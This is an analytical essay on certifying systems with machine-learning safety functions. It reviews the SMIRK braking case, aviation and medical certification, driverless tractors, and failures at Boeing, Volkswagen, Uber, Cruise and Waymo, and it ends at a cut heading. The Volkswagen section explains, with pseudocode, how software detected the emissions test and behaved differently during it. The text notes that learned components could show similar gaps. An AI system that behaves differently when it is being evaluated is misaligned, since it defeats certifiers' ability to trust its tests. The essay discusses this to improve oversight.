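*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and the safety case for its learned component. A Swedish research institute, a university and four engineering companies spent two years on the project. They followed AMLAS, the University of York's method for such safety cases, which calls for 34 items of evidence. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

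The system brakes only if several checks agree. A radar detects an object, and a short program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network, the "safety cage", then checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data. It compresses that part of the image and tries to rebuild it. This works badly for unfamiliar things, so the system rejects the detection if the error is large. If the result also meets a few hand-written plausibility rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full force.

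SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. In the hazard analysis, missing a pedestrian counts as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason counts as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available network with about 7.5 million weights. The team generated all the images in the simulator, using eight human figures, each in 616 variations of speed, direction and distance, and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. They used three figures for training, two for the developers' own tests, and three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification. The network was therefore verified on figures that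 were not in its training data. But the 208,884 verification images contain only those three figures, so they cover much less human variety than their number suggests.

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had no part in developing the network, led the final tests. The table gives their main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
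| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector exceeded the limit on false detections until the team added the cage, which rejected every simple shape. About half of the detector's 330 false detections were pyramids. The others were children it had found but outlined inaccurately, and braking for them would have been correct.

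The false-detection rate also depends on the mix of images. Pedestrians appear in 97% of them, so there were few opportunities to mistake something else for a person. The detector alone reported a pedestrian in roughly 3% of the images that contained none. On a real country road, where most images would contain nobody, the rate per image could be far higher than in the table.

The last row contains a discrepancy. Under the written requirement, the component may miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results apply a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but its rate of 2.3% would fail the written one. One of the two limits may be a mistake, and an assessor would have to find out which, because the component passes only if the limit is 3%.

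### The construction worker and the two collisions

The safety cage removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but caused 2,762 more pedestrians to be missed, about nine for each false detection it removed.

| Pedestrian in the verification images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

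The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The child's high totals come mostly from distances beyond 80 metres, where a child covers few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. The human figures used in training were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The cage was designed to reject unfamiliar objects such as cones, and it probably rejected the worker because he also looked unfamiliar. The project's log of erroneous behaviour lists distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the cage's poor performance at close range, but not the worker.

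These are counts of images, but a certifier would want to know how many times the car would have failed to brake. The worker's 616 scenes contain about 110 images each, so the extra misses could be four images in every scene, which might be harmless, or every image in 23 scenes, in which case the car would never react in those scenes. The misses were probably clustered to some extent, since random misses would have produced far fewer sequences with two or more. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the cage has rejected it, so one bad image could affect the rest of an approach.

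Tests of the whole system could resolve this, but the team ran few of them. They reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of settings occurs at least once, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK started braking in all 50 runs. Even if these runs had been a random sample of real situations, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule.

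The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. Both runs passed because the test only required the car to start braking. In one of them, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Firm braking from that distance, at 7 m/s², would have reduced the speed to about 6 metres per second before the impact. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the car slowed so little. They report no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, so the warning may have come late or the simulated brakes may have responded slowly. Either cause would lie outside the learned component, so engineers preparing a safety case for that component alone would have little reason to look for it.

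All this criticism is possible only because the team published so much. The safety case went through workshops and peer review, but no certification body had to approve it.

### Aircraft software at the lowest useful level

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue that a neural network can already meet the aviation standard DO-178C at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They went through the standard's objectives on paper for a network that finishes learning before it enters service, such as one that recognises airport signs in camera images.

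Aviation software teams normally write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Dmitriev and colleagues move the training out of this sequence by having the system engineers train the network and hand it to the programmers. The programmers treat the network as the low-level requirements because it specifies every multiplication and addition. Nobody can trace its weights to a purpose or review them for accuracy, but level D doesn't require either, since it has no objectives for low-level requirements.

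One level D objective could still be an obstacle. If a program reads its settings from a separate data file, the applicant has to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. A file of weights would seem to fall under this rule, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider that verification impossible for a large network. They avoid the objective by not storing the weights in such a file. The network would calculate the same outputs either way, so an authority might reasonably ask why the applicant's obligations should depend on where the weights are stored.

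The argument does not extend to level C, which brings back the objectives for low-level requirements. At level D, the network's behaviour is checked mainly by testing it against high-level requirements written in ordinary language. This may be quite adequate for a sign reader, even though nobody understands the network, because little depends on it when the pilot can also look out of the window.

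The term "low criticality" can also mislead, because aviation levels consider effects on the aircraft and its crew. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) try out certification on a network that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft. They combine the results of automated and manual checks into a measure of confidence in the component. Mistaking a family car for a military vehicle may not affect the aircraft or its crew, but the consequences for the family depend on who uses the information.

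### Landing guidance and the secrets of graphics chips

Landing guidance is a more demanding use, because a wrong runway position could cause a crash. EASA studied this use with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for pilots. Their joint reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, developed the W-shaped process that EASA's later guidance adopted. According to Flaherty, the second report also covers the software and hardware on which the network runs, ways of explaining its outputs, and a safety assessment. The reports were studies of method and did not certify a product.

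The chip may be as hard to certify as the network, and even perfect training records would not solve the chip's problems. Flaherty describes developers who reverse-engineered part of the driver software for a graphics processor but could not get the information they needed to finish, even after signing legal agreements. Manufacturers release a new design about every 18 months and often correct driver faults without telling anyone. A graphics processor can also take over the connection to the main memory and delay the central processor, which may be running other flight software.

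### An artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas is an automatic insulin pump that also predicts the patient's future glucose levels. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) built a neural network to make these predictions and a safety case around it. They argue separately that the dosing program is safe if the predictions are accurate and that the predictions are accurate enough. An assessor can then examine the dosing program by conventional methods.

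Some of the requirements for the network come from physiology, a source that pedestrian detection lacks. For example, more insulin should lower the predicted glucose level, and a meal should raise it. Bagheri and colleagues stated such rules in terms of the network's inputs and outputs and checked them with formal verification. This can reveal that a network has learned a dangerous relationship from its data, such as predicting higher glucose after insulin.

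But the rules have to be right. One says that exercise lowers glucose, whereas a short, intense effort can raise it in people with type 1 diabetes, so a network could satisfy the rule and still be wrong about a sprinter's glucose. Another requires the controller to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times. A pump that delivers only insulin cannot guarantee the lower limit, because it can stop lowering the patient's glucose but can't raise it.

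Bagheri and colleagues also had to decide whether each claim applies to one patient or a population, since people respond differently to the same dose. They leave the network's integration into the device for later work and assume that others have examined the sensor and pump. Their safety case therefore covers only part of what a regulator would need for a complete device.

Regulators have nevertheless approved artificial pancreases that learn from data. According to Bagheri and colleagues, Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with simple linear regression, which multiplies recent readings by fitted numbers and adds the results. A reviewer can read the formula and see how each reading affects the prediction. Tandem's choice suggests that manufacturers can also seek certification by using a model simple enough to inspect, although this would not work for recognising people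 in images.

### Driverless tractors in ports

Among these cases, the Oxa tractor comes closest to a full certification of a learned safety function. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, certified a driverless terminal tractor under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. The tractor moves trailers around ports, distribution centres and industrial yards. Oxa, the British company that developed its driving system, takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle. Site operators must still assess the risks of using it in their workplaces.

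*Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD examined the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says the tractor is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Neither article gives the type of network, the training data, how often the system misses people, the required level of rigour, or the speeds and weather for which the certificate is valid. They also don't say whether the weights are frozen or whether a conventional sensor can stop the tractor if the AI misses someone. Oxa may well have given TÜV SÜD excellent answers to all these questions, but someone who works in the yard can't tell from the coverage.

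Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that from 20 January 2027 manufacturers can no longer declare compliance themselves for machinery that relies on machine learning for safety. This is the broad reading of the regulation's disputed phrase about "self-evolving behaviour". TÜV SÜD uses the same phrase to describe its services, so its description doesn't show whether the phrase covers frozen models. If frozen models aren't covered, Oxa may have sought an assessment that the law did not require, which would be to its credit.

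Claims about such assessments need careful reading because manufacturers and assessors can describe them differently. In July 2025, TÜV SÜD (2025) announced that it had assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of an autonomous tractor from the Munich company Fernride under the older Machinery Directive. Drastic News' *Safety and cybersecurity concept for autonomous terminal tractor tested* reports that the assessors used ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. TÜV SÜD described the assessment as preparing the way for further steps towards the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Fernride (2025) presented the result as a certification confirming that its vehicle platform, including sensors, computers and software, met EU standards. However, a concept only sets out how a machine is supposed to be safe, and a large part of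 certification is checking whether the finished machine matches it.

Another company, Embotech, obtained a type-examination certificate from TÜV SÜD for driverless tractors in gated industrial areas, according to the trade site EVMagz. If Oxa's tractor is the first certified by TÜV SÜD in which AI performs safety functions, the safety functions in Embotech's certificate presumably rely on conventional technology, even if AI helps with the driving. This would be the monitor approach, which suits a yard because the vehicles are slow, fences keep most people out, and stopping is usually safe.

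The first Oxa tractors will work in live port operations in Dubai, where European law does not apply. The earliest operating record will therefore come from a place with little rain or snow, and a buyer in Hamburg would need to find out how much of it applies to conditions there.

### How the projects made certification manageable

Each project reduced the problem before trying to solve it.

| Project | Possible harm | Main restriction | What helps if the network fails |
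|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Death of a pedestrian | Clear day, empty country road, one upright pedestrian | The driver, after a missed pedestrian |
| Dmitriev and colleagues | Minor effects on the flight | Level D only | Little depends on the network |
| Bagheri and colleagues | Dangerously high or low glucose | A defined patient or population | Dosing stops if the measured glucose is too low |
| Oxa's tractor | Injury or death of a worker | Ports, distribution centres and yards | No backup mentioned in the coverage |

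Freezing the model is the most common restriction. Dmitriev and colleagues state it as an assumption, and SMIRK's final tests used one fixed version. It is also the least burdensome restriction, since a company can still retrain the model in its laboratory. But freezing only ensures that the certifier and the customer get the same network.

Lowering the integrity level works in theory for aircraft but would not help with a braking system that can kill someone. SMIRK's developers instead narrowed the operational design domain, but still needed 34 items of evidence for one component. The existing results would not cover night driving, so extending the domain to include it would require new images and probably a new threshold for the safety cage, whose measure of what is familiar is based entirely on daytime scenes.

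The backups differ more than the table shows. SMIRK's hazard analysis assumes an attentive driver, and a driverless tractor has none on board. An artificial pancreas can compare the measured glucose with a fixed limit without using the network. In a port, the equivalent would be a laser scanner that stops the tractor for any obstacle, including a worker the network missed. The most useful fact Oxa could add to the public account is probably whether its tractor has such a scanner.

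### What engineers and assessors report

Borg and colleagues describe their experience of producing such evidence, based on joint work and project meetings, not interviews or a survey. Their account gives the impressions of one group of partners. They found safety engineering compatible with an early, informal prototype, which they built before adopting the formal methods. They also spent considerable time agreeing on what counted as a false detection. Newcomers found it hard to accept that a detection of a child could count as false because the outline was poor.

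Partner companies were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might imply liability, and legal discussions could halt research. The team largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what, even though a safety assessor normally wants to know who did each piece of work and whether that person was independent. Companies this worried about a system that exists only in a simulator are unlikely to publish the safety case for a real car.

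The rules that assessors apply rarely specify how to measure the properties they require. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme for AI that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certifier CertX. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and found no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use, so they identified 95 technical methods themselves. Many of the available software tools had been developed largely independently of the regulations, and it was uncertain whether their results would count as proof of compliance.

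The current scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them. Of the objectives, 62 concern human oversight, 36 reliability and two safety. Forster and colleagues wrote the scheme for AI in general, and some of the reliability objectives also bear on safety, but a certifier of braking systems would still have to add a good deal. The evidence again starts with the manufacturer, because the applicant carries out the initial risk assessment and the certifier then checks it.

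### The attempts that nobody announces

Companies choose which products to submit and which results to announce, so the public cases are unrepresentative. A manufacturer whose detector failed an assessment would probably fix it or withdraw quietly. The value of a certificate depends on how often the assessor rejects unsafe designs, which cannot be estimated from a list of successes.

Suppose half of all submitted designs are safe enough, and an assessor passes 95% of them. A certified design then has a 95% chance of being safe if she passes 5% of the unsafe designs, but only a 61% chance if she passes 60% of them. Readers could not tell from a press release announcing the certification which case applies.

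Certifiers could publish how many applications they reject and why, without naming the companies. Researchers could also test assessors by planting faults in a safety case, much as the 2014 workshop on safety standards proposed for programs. SMIRK would suit this test because its code, data and safety argument are public and no company's product is at stake. The experiment seems worthwhile because the SMIRK paper still contains conflicting limits of 1% and 3%, even though engineers from the partner companies formally inspected the requirements and a separate team led the verification.

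## What accident and fraud investigations show about reliance on manufacturers

Companies seldom publish the records behind a failed approval, but investigators can demand them after people have died or a company has broken the law. For its inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX, a committee of the US Congress obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Such files include material that certifiers rarely see, such as messages engineers sent each other without expecting outsiders to read them.

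Reliance on a manufacturer can fail in at least three ways. The standard may not cover the hazard, the manufacturer may not follow the standard, or the certifier may lack facts that the manufacturer has. These failures need different remedies, since a stricter standard does little if the manufacturer ignores it, and a better compliance audit won't find a hazard that the standard leaves out.

### The flight-control function in the Boeing 737 MAX

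The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner from 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false data from one sensor triggered a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no learned component, so the case is evidence about the practice of trusting a manufacturer but not about machine learning.

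The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines, but the 737 sits too low for them, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust could then raise the nose further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots also felt the control column slacken during a test manoeuvre in which the rules require a smooth force. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

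Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had shown the same fault the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the cut-out switches, which would have been the most useful information for the next crew.

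### How Boeing rated the hazard

Fowler's distinction between failing to act and acting wrongly applies to MCAS. Both crashes happened because MCAS acted when it should not have, but the warning light Boeing considered was for an MCAS that failed to act. In 2014, Boeing staff discussed rating that failure as minor with a warning and major without one.

US accident investigators reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated erroneous MCAS activation as a major failure. A major failure may occur about once per 100,000 flight hours, whereas a catastrophic one may occur at most once per billion hours and must never result from a single fault. The major rating therefore meant that Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

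The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. Federal guidance allows them four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in successive versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. One slow reaction was too little evidence to estimate how airline pilots would perform, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on four seconds.

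The tests Boeing did run were also too easy. According to the accident investigators, its simulator trials reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that triggered it. The test pilots therefore never had to deal with the shaking control column and the false speed and altitude warnings that the fault also causes.

### How MCAS gained authority

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

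A change of this kind should lead to a new impact analysis and a reassessment of the hazard. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed. It also found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessment or identified the possible extra workload for the crew.

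Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### What Boeing's delegates and the FAA knew

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the older speed trim system. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA, under powers the agency had delegated to the company, agreed.

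In December 2015, one of these delegates asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, engineers asked about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, but it did not do so in either crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, neither Boeing nor the delegate passed these concerns to the FAA, because no specific rule required it.

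The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing says it repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the agency and described it as new, and FAA staff observed the stronger version during flight tests. But JATR found that the information reached separate groups in fragments. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS.

By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had originally kept two safety analyses relevant to MCAS for its own approval, but delegated both in the last few months before certification.

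Even a correct approval can mean little if it rests on outdated facts. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the stronger MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the change agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

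A certifier that has the facts can still judge badly, as the FAA did in a separate dispute over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, opposed accepting Boeing's design, but FAA managers accepted it anyway. The cable played no part in the crashes.

### Compliance and the law after the crashes

All three failures occurred in the MAX case. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft did not fully cover the hazard because it focuses on what has changed and what the change affects. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. JATR recommended that certifiers also examine parts that affect a change.

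Boeing did not follow its own requirement that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, and the FAA did not have the ten-second result or the delegates' questions. Even so, an unfinished FAA review from February 2019, between the two crashes, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations. If that review was right, a team could comply with the rules and still produce this aircraft. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, concluded more generally that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

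The committee thought the withheld test result was a strong reason to require manufacturers to disclose such information. Congress did so in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Applicants must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new members of a company's delegated unit, and the company may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the related safety findings.

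These provisions match the failures in the MAX case quite closely, but they still require someone at the company to recognise that a fact is critical and report it. In 2016, a Boeing engineer replied that repeated activation was probably not a safety issue. If he believed that, a duty to disclose safety-critical information might not have changed what Boeing told the FAA.

### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

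Volkswagen's diesel cars are a simpler case, because the company deliberately broke a law that covered the problem. In the official US emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds without steering. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in its September 2015 notice of violation that Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

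When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced their effectiveness, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The logic amounts to a single decision:

`if test_detected: full_controls() else: reduced_controls()`

A certifier who tests only on the rollers will see just the first branch. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the 3/n rule assumes that tests resemble normal use, and Volkswagen had written software that made the cars behave differently during tests.

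Accurate process evidence could have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because an auditor who traced the code back to its requirements would have found a branch with no legitimate purpose. American law already required carmakers to disclose such functions in their applications, but Volkswagen left this one out. The certifier therefore had a false file and consistent results from a test that the car could recognise.

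Independent researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had far exceeded the emissions limit, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that achieved little. It admitted cheating on emissions tests in September 2015, after regulators had refused to certify its next diesel models, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

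Volkswagen improved the deception after selling the cars. According to the facts it accepted in its guilty plea, employees added the steering-wheel check in a later software update, which they told regulators and customers would improve the vehicles. Approval of the original software would not have covered this change.

A learned component could produce a similar gap without any intent to deceive, for instance if engineers trained a pedestrian detector mostly on pictures of test mannequins. The detector's code would contain no suspicious branch, so only tests outside the official conditions could reveal the problem.

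### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, includes what the car's software recorded before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
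|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

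The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked them steadily and consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, the car could have stopped in about 38 metres, so a correct prediction at that point would probably have saved her.

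The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms, and it expected the human operator to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Its designers had not provided for hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

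The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes responded instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In a simulation by Volvo, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but even a much less effective system would have been a useful backup.

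That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. The company lacked staff with a background in safety management.

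Several of the dangerous features were design decisions that a reviewer could have read on paper: discarding an object's history, waiting one second, and switching off the backup. An ordinary hazard analysis would have covered the case of someone crossing away from a crosswalk while the operator is distracted. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company still had not corrected this combination of features.

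The three failures are harder to separate here because there was hardly any standard to violate and no certifier to inform. Federal guidance gave no means of evaluating an automated driving system, and the NTSB found Arizona's oversight of testing insufficient. The NTSB's recommendations to NHTSA, the federal regulator, included new requirements for companies that test such systems. NHTSA (2020) restated the recommendations in its reply.

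### What Cruise's regulators did not see

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the event as a side-impact collision, and the taxi started to pull over while she was trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

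Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A reviewer could have asked how the software would determine that before moving the car.

Cruise initially told some regulators that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its summary of the findings, Cruise stresses that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings of 3 October. In those briefings, staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging.

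IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident* adds that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and that Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. Luu, who published an abridged version of the lawyers' report, considers this behaviour normal in technology companies. If he is right, certifiers should expect more of it as those companies start building vehicles.

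The lawyers' finding also has limits. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. A judge at California's utilities regulator nevertheless told Cruise to attach the report to its proposed settlement, as Cruise (2024) acknowledged in a filing. To learn how Cruise had treated regulators, the regulator was thus relying on an inquiry that Cruise had paid for.

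The finding about intent concerned the oral briefings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation. That report omitted the dragging, which Cruise did mention in a later report to NHTSA, due 30 days after the crash.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors replaced nearly all its managers. The state could respond quickly and forcefully by suspending the permit, but only after it had learned what had happened.

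### Waymo and the school buses

A more recent investigation concerns Waymo, a company with a far better safety record. NHTSA opened it in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo's vehicles had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those incidents happened after Waymo had described software changes meant to solve the problem. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

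Traffic law clearly requires cars to stop for school buses, but the federal vehicle standards against which American manufacturers certify their own cars contain no test for this. Waymo's robotaxis could therefore meet every applicable vehicle standard and still break a rule that protects children. No approval procedure required Waymo to show NHTSA beforehand that its cars would follow this rule.

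The cars hit nobody, so the passes also would not have appeared in the crash reports that operators must send to the federal government. Waymo's low injury rate is therefore compatible with its trouble with school buses. The evidence came from a bystander's video and the cameras on the school buses, much as the evidence against Volkswagen had come from portable instruments. Both cases support giving the certifier data from normal use that the manufacturer has not selected.

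### Why the cases give no failure rates

These investigations began because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often manufacturers withhold facts or how often trust in them is misplaced. Most accidents could involve concealment even if few manufacturers conceal anything. Suppose certifiers approve 1,000 designs, and the makers of 50 withhold something important. If 10% of those 50 designs later have a serious accident, and 0.1% of the other 950 do, there would be about five accidents with withheld facts and one without. Investigators would find concealment in about five-sixths of the accidents, even though the makers of 95% of the designs had been open.

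Operating records can supply an accident rate, such as the five-year worldwide average JATR gives of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. But this rate also depends on design, maintenance, training and air traffic control, so it doesn't isolate the effect of trusting manufacturers. Records also omit any concealment that nobody has discovered and that hasn't caused an accident.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The December 2015 email asking about a single sensor stands out among 600,000 pages because readers know what happened. Engineers working on safe aircraft have probably asked many similar questions and received correct answers. To learn whether such an email is a useful warning sign, researchers would have to compare the files of aircraft that crashed with those of aircraft that did not.

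A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes refute the idea that compliance guarantees safety, and the Volkswagen case shows that a car can pass every official test by detecting when it is being tested. Investigators can also trace causes closely enough to suggest remedies, such as a second sensor or a test on the road.

To estimate how common these failures are, certifiers would have to choose approved projects at random and examine them as thoroughly as investigators examine a crash. If they examined 60 projects and found no withheld safety-critical fact, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 5% on the share of projects with such a fact, provided they would have noticed one.

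## Checks by the certifier on the system in use

Even a thorough inspection of a company's files covers only what its employees wrote down. A certifier can also record what a machine does after sale and compare it with what the manufacturer said it would do. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta want to make this comparison part of certification, in a procedure they call a certification game.

### The certification game

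Skysong Innovations' *Optimizing Safety Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a notice to potential licensees, describes a repeated exchange between a manufacturer and a certifier. The manufacturer works out which information it has to share for an accurate safety assessment and keeps the rest secret. The certifier uses the shared information to infer an operational model, which describes what the system does in use, and assesses the system's safety from that model. They repeat these steps until the certifier can reach a conclusion.

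The manufacturer of an insulin pump might disclose that the pump switches between three modes at certain glucose levels, without disclosing the code. The certifier records glucose readings, meals and insulin doses for several weeks and infers a model of the pump from them. If the model contains a switch at a glucose level that the specification does not mention, the manufacturer could disclose another rule, correct the specification, or supply recordings showing that the certifier was mistaken. It would reveal more only where the model and the specification disagree.

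This check produces product evidence from real use. In principle, the check works the same way whether engineers wrote the pump's rules or a neural network learned them, because the certifier looks only at inputs and outputs.

The manufacturer in this game wants the assessment to be accurate, but one with a defect to hide would choose its disclosures differently. Trade secrets are also only partly protected, because a model accurate enough to check a pump reveals much of the pump's control logic. The certifier would have to keep the model confidential, although a competitor could buy a pump and make similar recordings.

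### Hybrid automata and reach sets

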